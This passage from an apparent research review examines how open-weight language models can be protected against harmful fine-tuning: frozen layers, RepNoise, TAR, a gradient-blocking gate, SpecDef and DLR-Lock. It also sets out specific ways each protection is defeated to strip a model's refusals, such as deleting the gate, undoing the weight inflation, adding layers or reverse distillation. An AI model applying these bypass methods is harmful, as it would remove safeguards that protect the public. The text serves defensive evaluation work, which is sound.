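Against a deliberate attacker, freezing mainly raises the number of harmful examples needed. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rises from about five to somewhere between 10 and 25, which takes the attacker almost no extra effort. Freezing could still be worthwhile alongside a filter. If a filter removed 95 of 100 harmful examples, freezing might protect the model against the remaining five, though Lee and colleagues did not test this combination. The attacker could respond by uploading more examples or disguising them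 as ordinary ones. An attacker who has downloaded the model can simply unfreeze the layers.

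## When the editable weights can make up for the protected ones

Lee and colleagues froze all but one of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers, and an attacker who trained the remaining layer still got the model to stop refusing. The editable weights often only have to cancel one part of what the frozen weights compute, rather than reproduce it, and cancelling that part can take very few numbers.

### Cancelling a frozen refusal signal

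Take a model whose residual stream holds three numbers. The first two describe the request and the third is a refusal signal. The model refuses if the third number is above 1 at the output. Frozen layers turn two different harmful requests into

A = (3, 1, 4) and B = (1, 2, 4),

and a harmless request into (2, 2, 0). One editable layer follows. It multiplies the third number by −c and adds the result back to the stream, so a signal of 4 becomes 4(1 − c). Before the attack, c is 0 and the model refuses both harmful requests. At c = 1 they become (3, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0), and the model answers them. The harmless request stays the same because it had no signal to cancel. The frozen weights still produce the 4 every time.

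Gradient descent finds this edit quickly. If the attacker minimises ½[4(1 − c)]², the gradient is −16(1 − c). With a learning rate of 0.05, the first step moves c to 0.8 and reduces the signal to 0.8, which is below the threshold. The second step reduces the signal to 0.16.

Making the frozen signal stronger doesn't help the provider much. If the frozen layers write 8 instead of 4, c = 1 still cancels the signal, because the correction grows with it. The gradient is four times as large, so training now diverges at a learning rate of 0.05. Lowering the rate to 0.0125 gives the same sequence of values for c as before.

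The attack would fail if the frozen layers turned both harmful requests into (0, 0, 4). Cancelling the signal would then leave (0, 0, 0) for both, so no later layer could give A and B different answers. The attack's success therefore depends largely on whether the protected weights only add a signal or also erase the request's content.

### What a limited edit can represent

Several theorems describe which functions a partly frozen network can compute after the best possible edit. Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, begin with a network of L frozen matrices and no non-linear functions. The attacker wants it to behave like a single matrix W̄ and may add a LoRA adapter of rank R to every layer. If E is the difference between W̄ and the product of the frozen matrices, the smallest error that the attacker can reach is

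σ_{RL+1}(E),

the size of the (RL + 1)th largest rank-1 piece of E. The ranks of the adapters add up across layers, so rank-4 adapters on 32 layers can correct a difference of rank 128. The result requires certain matrices to be invertible, which random ones almost always are.

If the attacker can rewrite a whole matrix, one is enough in this linear setting. With every other matrix frozen and invertible, the attacker sets

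W_j′ = (W_L ⋯ W_{j+1})⁻¹ W̄ (W_{j−1} ⋯ W_1)⁻¹,

and the product is exactly W̄. It doesn't matter which layer j is. The new matrix undoes the frozen layers on both sides.

Non-linear networks are harder to adapt, but Zeng and Lee prove a similar result for fully connected networks with ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero. Adapters can make a frozen network match any smaller target exactly if their rank is at least

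width × (depth of target ÷ depth of frozen network),

and the attacker can also change the biases (constants that each layer adds). Matching a 4-layer target with a 32-layer network of width 4,096 takes rank 512. The frozen weights can be random. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the adapters then contain about twice as many trainable numbers as the target network has weights. For transformers, they prove that adapters of rank half the embedding size can turn one model into any other of the same size, but they leave out the residual connections, which every current language model has.

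Giannou, Rajput and Papailiopoulos (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers*, allow even less. A layer in their network computes

σ(ΓWx + β),

where W is random and frozen, σ is ReLU, and the attacker can change only β and the diagonal matrix Γ, which rescales each neuron. They prove that tuning these scales and shifts can reproduce any ReLU network of width d and depth l, given a frozen network twice as deep whose layers alternate between widths d² and d. With residual connections, a narrower but deeper frozen network also works.

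The network must be much wider than the one it copies. Copying a network of width 100, for example, takes layers of width 10,000. A 32-layer transformer with a 4,096-dimensional residual stream and two normalisations per layer has about 262,000 normalisation scales. Even if the theorem covered transformers, that would only be enough to copy a network with about 131,000 weights. These theorems assume that the frozen weights contain nothing useful, so the editable weights have to encode the whole target. An attacker who downloads a language model starts from a much better position, because its frozen weights are already useful.

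### How pretraining shrinks the edit

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how much pretraining helps. They trained a short vector v and used a fixed random projection P to spread it over all the model's weights:

θ = θ₀ + Pv,

where θ₀ is the pretrained model. A task's intrinsic dimension is the smallest length of v that reaches 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. For RoBERTa-Large, a text classifier with hundreds of millions of weights, it was 207 for judging whether two sentences mean the same and 774 for the same task with questions. The smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608 and 8,030. When they pretrained a model from scratch, the intrinsic dimension of six tasks kept falling as pretraining went on, and it was generally lower in larger models.

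Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, pushed this much further with a method called TinyLoRA. It changes each matrix to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ,

where U, Σ and V come from the largest rank-1 pieces of W, the P's are small fixed random matrices, and training changes only the v's, which many matrices share. With 13 trained numbers, 26 bytes in all, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. With 120 it reached 95%. On six maths benchmarks, most of them harder, 13 numbers raised its average from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% for training all 7.6 billion weights.

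Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only needed to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers. They also mention that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. All the tests were in maths.

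Leaving 13 weights editable does not necessarily make a model insecure, because in both methods the few trained numbers change weights all over the model. *How Low Can You Go* (2026), which builds on TinyLoRA, gives figures that imply 196 adapted matrices in Qwen2.5-7B. Protecting most of those matrices would block most of that update. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports on training randomly chosen parameters, which is closer to partial protection. Training as few as 10 to 100 of them recovered up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. A provider would choose the protected weights deliberately, but would have to leave far more than tens of thousands editable for the release to be worth making.

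### A solution that exists and a solution that training finds

None of the theorems above guarantees that gradient descent will find the right edit. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which success depends on the starting weights. A model multiplies its input by ab, and the attacker wants ab = 1. If the model is released with a = 0 and b = 1, it outputs only zero, but one gradient step of size 1 moves a to 1. If it is released with both weights at zero, it behaves identically, but both gradients are zero, so training never changes the weights.

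Suppose the provider now protects b. If b = 0.01, the attacker needs a = 100. With a learning rate of 1, each step shrinks the error by only 0.01%, so bringing it down to 1% takes about 46,000 steps. With a learning rate of 10,000, the attacker finishes in one step. Protecting b stops the attacker only if b = 0, because then no value of a works.

Large networks are harder for an attacker to train, because a learning rate that suits one part may be far too high for another. But the attacker can also rescale the weights before training. In one run with a small BERT model that had unlearned a task, Rosati and colleagues multiplied the query weights and divided the key weights by the same factor, which left every output unchanged. Relearning the task then took 25 steps instead of 280. Slow training under one set-up is therefore weak evidence that the protected weights will stop an attacker.

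The training signal matters too. With the same 13 trainable numbers, Morris and colleagues got 91% on GSM8K from reinforcement learning but only 83% from supervised fine-tuning on worked answers, even though both methods could reach the same models. Lee and colleagues trained on written answers in their freezing experiments, and Huang and colleagues limit their attacker to that kind of training, so neither result would show what an attacker might gain by training on scores, as in reinforcement learning.

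### Eliciting a skill and teaching one

An attacker has much less to do if the model already has the skill. *Bits That Count* measures how much generalisable information a model absorbs in training, and finds that eliciting an existing capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits in one example were enough to produce a large share of the model's maximum performance. Removing refusal from a model that knows the answers is elicitation, which fits Qi and colleagues' finding that ten examples were enough to do it.

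Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the cost of adapting a model as the length of the shortest program that reaches a score δ on a task T when it can use the model's weights θ:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }.

The program can contain training examples, adapter weights or just a prompt. In tests on maths, translation and following instructions, programs of 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some tasks. Models that had only been pretrained could often reach the same scores, but typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes. Further training by the developer cut the size needed by several orders of magnitude. The tests didn't include harmful tasks, but if those behave the same way, training a chat model to be helpful also reduces the size of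 the program an attacker needs.

The adapter that Lee and colleagues trained on one Llama layer takes up roughly 850 kilobytes at 16 bits per number, more than five times the 151 kilobytes.

Having few editable weights is a more serious limit on teaching the model. *Bits That Count* uses the capacity of the trainable weights to predict when LoRA will do worse than full fine-tuning. The limit would still be high in any release that people would want to use. At the 2 bits per weight that Thinking Machines cites, 1% of an 8-billion-weight model could store about 20 megabytes, enough for dozens of compressed books. The attacker would also have to obtain the material and train on it, which may be a bigger obstacle than storage capacity.

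A provider also cannot tell from a model's answers which kind of task an attacker faces. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that a latent capability and an absent one may look the same in the model's behaviour.

### When a protected part sets a limit

Protected weights can limit what an attacker recovers if every route from the request to the answer passes through them and they discard something that the answer needs. Let S be the request, Z the output of the protected part and Y the final answer. Mutual information, I(S; Z), measures how many bits Z reveals about S. If Y depends on S only through Z, then

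I(S; Y) ≤ I(S; Z).

By the data processing inequality, later layers can't recover information about a request that earlier layers have discarded. Training the later layers doesn't change this, because their weights are fixed before a new request arrives and so contain no information about which request it will be.

If 1,000 equally likely requests each need a different answer, and the protected part passes on only one bit, such as "harmful" or "harmless", the later layers can answer at most two of the requests correctly, however much the attacker trains them. Ten bits can take 1,024 values, which is enough in principle for the later layers to tell all the requests apart. A residual stream of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can carry 65,536 bits per token, so a bottleneck would have to be far narrower than an ordinary layer to limit the attacker in this way.

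Merely freezing a layer doesn't make it a bottleneck. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025), the central theorem is that two different prompts almost never lead to the same internal state:

s ≠ s′ implies r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ), with probability one,

where r is the last token's final state. The proof has three steps. The state depends smoothly on the weights, so the weight settings that make two given prompts collide form a set of measure zero, like a thin curve on a plane. Random initialisation misses that set with probability one, and gradient descent can't push the weights into it. Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of comparisons on six models without finding a collision, and they wrote an algorithm that reconstructs the exact prompt from the internal states at one layer.

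The theorem assumes smooth activation functions and exact arithmetic, and someone can deliberately make it fail, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding or rounding the states coarsely. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that attention, normalisation and the matrices in MLPs can each map different vectors to the same output, so a transformer is invertible only if one restricts the inputs. The two papers are compatible because the theorem covers a finite set of prompts rather than all possible vectors. But two states can also differ by so little, or in such a tangled way, that later layers can't use the difference in practice. Vergara-Browne and colleagues mention that this is why earlier research looked at easily accessible information. The theorem means that ordinary frozen layers impose no information bound, but it doesn't show how hard the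 information is to use.

### Routes around a bottleneck

Residual connections are the most obvious way past a protected layer. In the ab model, protecting b at zero made recovery impossible. If the model instead computes a(bx + x), the input bypasses b, and the attacker only has to set a = 1. To prevent this, the provider must also protect the addition, and the protected block must subtract or overwrite the old contents of the residual stream. Even then, anyone who runs the surrounding code can save a copy of the stream before the block and add it back afterward.

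If the layers before the bottleneck are editable, an attacker can also train them to get harmful content past the protected part. Suppose the protected part passes the first two numbers of the stream when the third is zero and erases them otherwise. The attacker can train an earlier layer to set the third number to zero. If the protected part checks the content in a more sophisticated way, the earlier layers can learn to encode a harmful request so that it resembles a harmless one, and the layers after the bottleneck can learn to decode it. The inequality still holds, but the limit is now the most information the protected part can pass for *any* input, which has to be large for the model to be useful. A protected part that can pass a 500-word question about gardening can probably also pass a short, encoded question about explosives.

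An attacker with a downloaded model can also add modules. A new connection from the embeddings to a point after the bottleneck makes Y depend directly on S, so the inequality no longer applies to Z alone. Added layers can also defeat protections that only slow training. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) analyses defences that inflate a network's largest singular values (the factors by which its matrices stretch vectors) so that normal learning rates fail. If the largest singular value is M and the network has n layers, inserting at most (k − 1)n linear layers can reduce it to M^(1/k). For M = 10,000, n = 32 and k = 4, at most 96 extra layers reduce it to 10.

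### Only the last layers, or only the first

When only the last layers are editable, the attacker can't disguise a request before it reaches the frozen layers, and the editable layers receive only what the frozen layers output. Zeng and Lee prove that if the first layer of a ReLU network is random and frozen, then with probability one no tuning of the remaining layers can match a given one-layer target, even with far more trainable weights than the target has. One reason is that ReLU turns all negative numbers into zero, so different inputs can produce the same first-layer output.

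This result doesn't carry over directly to language models, which have residual connections and pretrained rather than random early layers. By the middle of the network, the residual stream probably contains both the request and much of what the model knows about it, so the last few layers may only need to cancel a refusal. They can do little new computation within one token, though each token they choose goes back through the whole network when the model writes the next one. Lee and colleagues got mixed results when only the last four layers were editable, with OLMo-2-13B keeping far more of its refusals than the other models.

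If only the first layers are editable, the attacker controls what the frozen layers receive but not what they do with it. The reachable answers are

{ P(h) : h is a state that the editable layers can produce },

where P is the frozen remainder. This set would be safe if P never produced a harmful answer from any state. However, the later layers of a useful model have to be able to write almost any text, if only to translate or quote it, so the set is likely to include harmful answers. Zeng and Lee cite work by Englert and Lazic from 2022 in which changing only the inputs to a random, frozen two-layer network was enough to make it highly accurate on a simple artificial task. In Lee and colleagues' freezing tests, opening the first layers generally helped the attacker more than opening the last ones.

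### What a real recovery bound would need

Experiments can only underestimate the recovery bound, so a guarantee would need to establish an upper limit on it. That requires much more than finding the weights responsible for refusal and freezing them.

The provider would have to enforce the route through the protected part, so that an attacker can't delete that part, copy the stream around it or attach a substitute. Huang and colleagues assume this enforcement, but an ordinary downloaded file can't provide it.

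The protected part would also have to withhold something that harmful answers need, however the editable layers before it change the request, while passing on enough to keep the model above the minimum level of usefulness. And the attacker must not be able to easily supply what is missing from training data, the editable weights or another model.

Finally, someone would have to prove that every attack in a stated class requires some minimum amount of work. Rosati and colleagues, in *Removing Information Content*, argue that such a proof must specify the trainable weights, the optimiser and the step sizes, and must hold even for the fastest rescaling of the model that the attacker can reach. They show that removing all information about a harmful task before release isn't enough, because their ab model can have no such information and still recover in one step. The program lengths that Vergara-Browne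 and colleagues measured don't provide a minimum either. Each is an upper bound on the shortest adaptation, whose length is uncomputable, so a shorter attack may always turn up.

No current language model is known to have a protected part that withholds what is needed to produce harmful answers, under every encoding, while leaving the model useful. Nor is there a current model for which anyone is known to have proved a minimum effort needed to recover harmful behaviour by changing its editable weights.

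## Modules built to resist further training

A provider may be able to make attacks harder in practice even without proving that they require a minimum amount of work. Fine-tuning changes weights by following gradients, so several groups have tried to build models whose gradients are missing, unstable or computationally intensive. The early attempts trained the whole model to resist fine-tuning, while three designs from 2026 change the model's structure.

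### Training a model to resist training

The best-known early defences are RepNoise and TAR. RepNoise pushes the model's internal states for harmful questions and answers towards random noise at every layer, so that an attacker has less to build on. TAR starts in a similar way when the aim is to suppress knowledge about weapons, and then rehearses the attack. In each round, as Kuo and colleagues describe it, TAR simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning, measures how harmful the result is, and adjusts the original weights to lower

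average of H(attack(θ)) over the simulated attacks,

where θ stands for the released weights and attack(θ) for the same weights after the simulated fine-tuning. Another term in the loss preserves ordinary abilities.

RepNoise's developers reported that a protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, and TAR's developers reported resistance to up to 5,000 training steps. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-ran the original tests on the released models. For RepNoise, they repeated each attack five times and changed only the order of the training examples, which they shuffled. At the two higher learning rates, the worst of the five runs gave almost the same harmfulness score as the undefended model. Re-running the attacks on TAR with new random seeds was also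 enough to break it.

Qi and colleagues recommend narrower claims, like the ratings for household safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, but it does not cover other tools or longer attacks.

The learning rate alone can determine whether a defence appears to work. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati and colleagues counted the training steps that models needed to pass 60% on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the TAR model was still at 31% after 510 steps. At 10⁻⁵, it passed 60% in about 66 steps, compared with 30 for RepNoise and 20 for undefended Llama-3.1-8B.

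Hossain and colleagues re-implemented seven defences that developers can apply before release and tested each on three models. TAR lowered the average harmful score under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two. The method from *Targeted Vaccine* and CTRL, another defence, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1, but attacks reached harmful scores of 0.70 or more. An attacker can also get past TAR without fine-tuning, by ablating refusal.

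This approach may struggle because the defender has to use optimisation to find weights on which optimisation fails, as Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*. They tried a simple version on a two-layer network that recognises handwritten digits, training it to keep its outputs the same while either moving the weights as far as possible or making the loss curve as sharply as possible. None of their runs made much progress towards either goal without changing the outputs. But anyone can achieve both by hand, by multiplying one layer by a large number and dividing the other by it. This supports building resistance into the structure directly, although an attacker can also undo that particular change by hand.

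### A gate that blocks harmful gradients

In *Gradient Immunity*, Huang and colleagues put a gate after the last transformer layer. The gate should change nothing during ordinary use, but during training it should stop harmful examples from sending any gradient back to the layers below. Gradients can reach those layers only through the gate, so a single module could in principle shield all of them.

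Let h be a token's state at the gate, written as a row of D numbers. The gate's "cubic layer" computes

O(h) = (hWhᵀ)h,

where W is a fixed D by D matrix. The part in brackets is a single number, so the layer only stretches or shrinks h. If G is the gradient arriving from above, the gradient that the layer passes down is

(Ghᵀ)hWᵀ + (hGᵀ)hW + (hWᵀhᵀ)G.

Each of the three terms contains hW or hWᵀ. If W is symmetric and hW = 0, the sum is zero and the layers below learn nothing from that token.

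To get such a W, the provider runs a set of harmful questions and answers through the model, collects their states, and looks for directions perpendicular to all of those states. The provider then uses these directions as the columns of V and sets W = VVᵀ. This makes hW = 0 for every harmful state h in the set, while harmless states usually have some component along the columns of V, so gradients can pass through.

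By itself the cubic layer would wreck the model's output, so an "inverse adapter" follows it. Writing y for O(h), the adapter computes

h = y(yWyᵀ)^(−1/3),

which recovers the original state, because yWyᵀ is the cube of the factor by which the cubic layer scaled h. On 500 harmless samples, the original model and the model with the recovered states always agreed on the most likely next token.

The exact version has two problems. When hW = 0, the cubic layer outputs zero, and nothing can recover h from zero. Perpendicular directions also run out quickly, because varied harmful texts soon fill all the available dimensions. The exact construction could handle at most 91 examples from one dataset and only 13 or 14 from another. Huang and colleagues therefore use the directions in which harmful states are smallest, and add an explicit rule. They compute

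r(h) = ‖hW‖ / ‖h‖

and set the gradient to zero whenever r(h) is at or below a threshold τ. For the main tests, τ is the largest ratio found in the provider's harmful reference data, so the gate blocks all of that data.

The rule that deletes the gradients of harmful examples seems to do all the blocking. If the state is a single number and W = 1, the cubic layer cubes h and the inverse adapter takes the cube root. At h = 0.1, the slope of the cube is 0.03, and the slope of the cube root at the resulting 0.001 is 33.3, so their product is 1. The same thing happens with more dimensions, because a gradient passes unchanged through two functions that together return their input. The adapter's large gradient therefore cancels out the cubic layer's small one. An attacker whose software differentiated the pair normally would get the full training signal.

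### What the gate was tested against

Huang and colleagues attacked Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B by fine-tuning the last five transformer layers on 100 harmful examples. The table gives attack success rates in per cent and the share of harmless examples whose gradients the gate let through. Antibody is an earlier defence they used for comparison.

| Model and dataset | Before attack | After: no defence | After: Antibody | After: gate | Harmless data let through |
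|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, JailbreakBench | 4 | 55 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 5 | 29 | 19 | 5 | 100% |
| Qwen, BeaverTails | 7 | 21.5 | 13.5 | 7 | 79% |
| Llama, JailbreakBench | 1 | 74 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Llama, HarmBench | 4 | 37 | 13 | 4 | 100% |
| Llama, BeaverTails | 3.5 | 78 | 7 | 3.5 | 69% |

With the gate, the attack success rate didn't change in any of the six settings. For JailbreakBench and HarmBench, the provider built the gate from the same 100 examples that the attacker then trained on. For BeaverTails, the provider used 100 examples for W and another 100 to set the threshold. The gate was therefore set up to block everything in the attack, and all five layers being trained were below it, so every gradient was zero and the model could hardly have changed. These tests confirm that the blocking works as designed, but a real attacker would bring examples that the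 provider had never seen.

Harmful examples left out of W still tended to have lower ratios than harmless ones, so the gate generalises to some extent. But the margin shrinks as the provider tries to cover more kinds of harm. On Qwen with BeaverTails, with the threshold set to block 95% of harmful data, the gate let through all harmless examples when the provider built it from about 200 harmful ones, but only a little over 60% when the provider used 500.

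Further training can also shift the states the gate depends on. Huang and colleagues continued training Qwen on harmless data that differed from the calibration data, keeping the threshold fixed. At a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵, the gate still blocked all the harmful examples but let through only 59% of harmless ones. At 3 × 10⁻⁴, it blocked no harmful examples. This suggests an attacker could train first on unusual harmless text at a high learning rate and then on harmful text. The attacker could also train the unembedding, which comes after the gate and still receives gradients.

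Deleting the gate would be simpler still. Together, the cubic layer and its inverse adapter are built to return their input unchanged, so removing both leaves the original model with all its layers trainable. Huang and colleagues' threat model excludes deletion, but their assumption that deletion takes much more effort than fine-tuning does not hold for a separate module like this one.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the provider train one new transformer block to do the work of both the inverse adapter and the block after it, so that deleting the cubic layer alone would break the model. In the tested models no transformer block follows the gate, so the provider would also have to move the gate to an earlier layer, where it would shield fewer of the weights. They call the fusion a preliminary feasibility check and say that the fused block does not yet cover the full range of states it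 would receive.

### Inflating the weights of a few layers

Rosati and colleagues try to make training unstable instead of blocking it. Gradient descent works only if the learning rate is small enough for the curvature of the loss, so a defender can force an attacker to use tiny learning rates by increasing that curvature. Their method, spectral deformation (SpecDef), increases the curvature without changing what the model computes.

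The provider picks a few weight matrices and factors each one as W = UΣVᵀ, where the diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values (W's stretch factors). The provider multiplies the largest of these by a number α to get a new diagonal matrix Σ̃, and releases W′ = UΣ̃Vᵀ. Directly after W′ comes an extra linear layer

C = UΣΣ̃⁻¹Uᵀ,

which shrinks the stretched directions back again, so that CW′ = W. The main experiments inflate the 25 largest singular values in five randomly chosen layers. For ten layers of gpt-oss-20b, the whole procedure takes less than 15 seconds.

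In the simplest case, a model that multiplies its input by 2 becomes one that multiplies by 20,000 and then by 0.0001. Suppose the attacker trains it to output 1 for an input of 1 by minimising ½(output − 1)². The gradient for the small weight is 20,000. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, one step moves that weight from 0.0001 to −0.1999, and the output changes from 2 to −3,998. Training is stable only at rates below about 5 × 10⁻⁹, and at those rates the weights in the rest of a network would barely move. Many language models already fail to learn at rates below 10⁻⁶.

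Rosati and colleagues tested this on a Llama-3.1-8B model that had unlearned the material in WMDP-Bio. Without SpecDef, further training raised its accuracy above 60% within 26 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With α = 10,000, all three runs at each of five learning rates diverged within about 13 steps, and accuracy was roughly 20%. They counted a run as diverged once its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had doubled. LoRA training on gpt-oss-20b also diverged at this setting. Before any attack, the model's scores on ordinary benchmarks changed by at most one point, even with α at a billion.

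The results for harmful fine-tuning were more mixed. At the lowest learning rate, an unmodified Llama-3.1-8B took 293 steps on BeaverTails to reach a harmful score of 0.62. With α = 1,000, the average score was 0.67 after 33 steps, although at least one of the three runs had diverged. Inflated weights produce larger gradients, which speed up the attack unless they are large enough to make training diverge. Only the largest multiplier in this test, one million, made every run diverge at every learning rate.

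### Undoing the inflation

An attacker can undo SpecDef by multiplying C and W′ together to recover W, as its developers acknowledge. If only a few layers are inflated, the attacker can instead freeze each inflated matrix and its compensating layer. The network then depends on the remaining weights exactly as the original did, apart from rounding, so the usual learning rates work again. The attacker can't train five of the 32 layers, but Lee and colleagues' freezing experiments suggest that the other 27 are more than enough to remove refusal.

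A provider might try to disguise which matrices belong together. Rosati and colleagues prove that this would not save the approach. They show, for bounded inputs and well-behaved activation functions, that the only way to raise the curvature without limit while leaving the model's outputs alone is to change the weight matrices. They then show how to reverse any such change. The attacker replaces each inflated matrix with a product of k matrices,

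W′ = (UΣ̃^(1/k)Uᵀ) ⋯ (UΣ̃^(1/k)Uᵀ)(UΣ̃^(1/k)Vᵀ),

each of which has only the kth root of the original stretch, at a cost of k − 1 extra layers per matrix. The attacker doesn't need to know how the provider did the inflating.

They checked this on the unlearned Llama model with one inflated layer. The table gives its accuracy on WMDP-Bio after the attack:

| Layers added | α = 10⁵ | α = 10⁶ | α = 10⁹ |
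|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 15% | 18% |
| 1 | 62% | 21% | 17% |
| 2 | 61% | 60% | 17% |
| 3 | 61% | 61% | 61% |

The pattern fits the theorem well. Training failed whenever each factor had a stretch of 1,000 or more (for example, the square root of 10⁶ or the cube root of 10⁹) and succeeded whenever the stretch was 316 or less. If M is the inflated stretch and m is the largest at which training succeeds, the attacker needs about log M / log m factors. If the provider makes α 10,000 times larger, from 10⁵ to 10⁹, the attacker therefore needs only two more layers.

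Inflating every layer increases the memory and computation an attacker needs, because moderate stretches multiply through the network. On SmolLM2-360M, a small chat model, the attacker had to make the model about 4 times larger for α = 10⁵, 6 times for 10⁶ and 10 times for 10⁷. At α = 10⁷, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 GB, and the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. Before SpecDef was applied, ten steps were enough to remove this model's refusals. If about ten were still enough, the attack would take little more than a minute.

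Rosati and colleagues conclude that their method is useful for safety, where nobody is trying to defeat it, but not for security. It could stop a user from accidentally removing a model's refusals. However, it does this by blocking all fine-tuning, even on harmless data, and fine-tuning is a large part of why anyone would want editable weights.

### Making every MLP expensive to train

Sakamoto and colleagues at Apple increase the memory or computation needed to train a model, in a way that rescaling cannot undo. Their method, DLR-Lock, replaces every MLP with a network that produces far more intermediate results for the same number of weights. A computer running the model can discard each result as soon as the next layer has used it. During training, the computer has to store the results or compute them again, because the gradient calculation needs them.

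The replacement is a long chain of thin layers, each of which computes

h_{i+1} = h_i + a_i U_i σ(V_i norm(h_i)).

V_i compresses the state from d numbers to r, σ is a non-linear function, U_i expands the result back to d numbers, and a_i is a trained scale. In Qwen3-0.6B, where d = 1,024, r is set to 32 and each MLP becomes a chain of 141 thin layers. Training must store about 3d numbers per token for each thin layer, or roughly 433,000 per token for each chain.

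The provider builds the chains by distillation. It first trains each chain separately to reproduce the output of the MLP it will replace. Small errors add up once all the chains are in place, so the provider then trains the chains together to match the original model's next-token probabilities.

Some quality is lost in the process, and more in larger models (all scores in per cent):

| Qwen3 model | MMLU: original | MMLU: locked | ARC-Challenge: original | ARC-Challenge: locked |
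|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 40.3 | 36.8 | 33.7 | 29.0 |
| 1.7B | 55.4 | 48.5 | 43.0 | 38.9 |
| 8B | 73.0 | 58.1 | 56.7 | 49.7 |

A fifteen-point loss on MMLU is large. Sakamoto and colleagues attribute it partly to the distillation data, which differ from Qwen's pretraining data, and partly to the distillation budget, which they did not increase for the larger models. Both explanations have some support. Tripling the second phase returned the smallest model's perplexity on Wikipedia text to its original level, and models that they had pretrained themselves lost less when they locked them with the same data. But those models scored close to chance on MMLU before locking, so they could not show a drop there.

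The locked model is also slower to run. With purpose-built code, the locked 8B model took 1.22 times as long as the original to process inputs of 32,000 tokens, and 2.35 times as long for inputs of 1,000.

### The 6.4-fold and 109-fold figures

To test how well the lock resists further training, Sakamoto and colleagues fine-tuned the original and locked versions of Qwen3-0.6B on Wikipedia text at several learning rates. The locked model never reached the original's best loss, and it needed 4.8 times as many tokens as the original to reach its own best loss. Its intermediate results also did not all fit in memory at the batch size used, so the computer had to calculate some of them twice, which raised the work per token by a third. Multiplying 4.8 by 4/3 gives 6.4, which they call a floor on the extra computation.

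The measured time differed by much more, with the locked model taking 109 times as many GPU-hours. This overstates the GPU time a competent attacker would need, because it comes from unoptimised code that launches thousands of tiny operations one at a time, and it includes the slow forward pass as well as the gradient calculation. Better code would reduce the time, but not to that of an ordinary model, because the gradient calculation has to write each large intermediate result to memory and read it back. In tests of a single chain, optimisation sped up the forward pass much more than the rest of the training step.

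This attack actually takes between 6.4 and 109 times the original compute. The lower figure is a minimum only for directly fine-tuning this model on this task. The same calculation gives 13.3 on Qwen3-1.7B and between 3.1 and 4.2 on the models that Sakamoto and colleagues pretrained themselves. An attacker who used smaller batches might also avoid the repeated calculations, though the hardware would then run less efficiently.

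Sakamoto and colleagues locked one of their own models with chains of different lengths, from 142 thin layers down to a single wide one, keeping the number of weights about the same. All the versions levelled off at about the same loss, clearly above the original's, so chain length does not explain why the locked model learns less well. Longer chains add memory and time per step, but the 4.8-fold difference in tokens must have another cause. Sakamoto and colleagues attribute it to the mismatch between the new architecture and the old one. Another possible cause is that modules distilled on a limited amount of text adapt less well than modules that went through the whole of pretraining.

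### Attacks on the locked model

Freezing the chains and training only the other weights doesn't remove the extra memory use. Gradients still have to pass through each chain to reach the attention blocks below it, which requires storing about d numbers for the normalisation step in every thin layer. At the batch size of the main experiment, the frozen chains alone take up about 70 GB.

LoRA on the attention blocks has the same problem. Without recomputation, every run exhausted an 80 GB GPU. With recomputation, LoRA was faster than full fine-tuning of the locked model but lowered its loss less, to 2.638 at best compared with 2.499. The original model reached 2.337.

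These attacks all train attention blocks throughout the network, but an attacker who only wants to remove refusal may not need to. Lee and colleagues got Llama-3.1-8B to stop refusing by training only the attention projections in its last layer. In a locked model, the gradient for those weights would pass through one chain instead of 28, which would eliminate most of the memory requirement.

Reverse distillation is the most important attack, because the attacker has to do it only once. The attacker runs the provider's procedure backwards, training ordinary MLPs to imitate the chains, and ends up with an unlocked model to fine-tune or share. For Qwen3-0.6B, this took at least 7.5 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, slightly more than the 6.3 × 10¹⁸ needed to lock the model and about 50 times as many as one ordinary fine-tuning run. The recovered model was still improving at that point. The attack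 also worked with two sets of ordinary web text in place of the text the provider had used for locking, though progress was slower.

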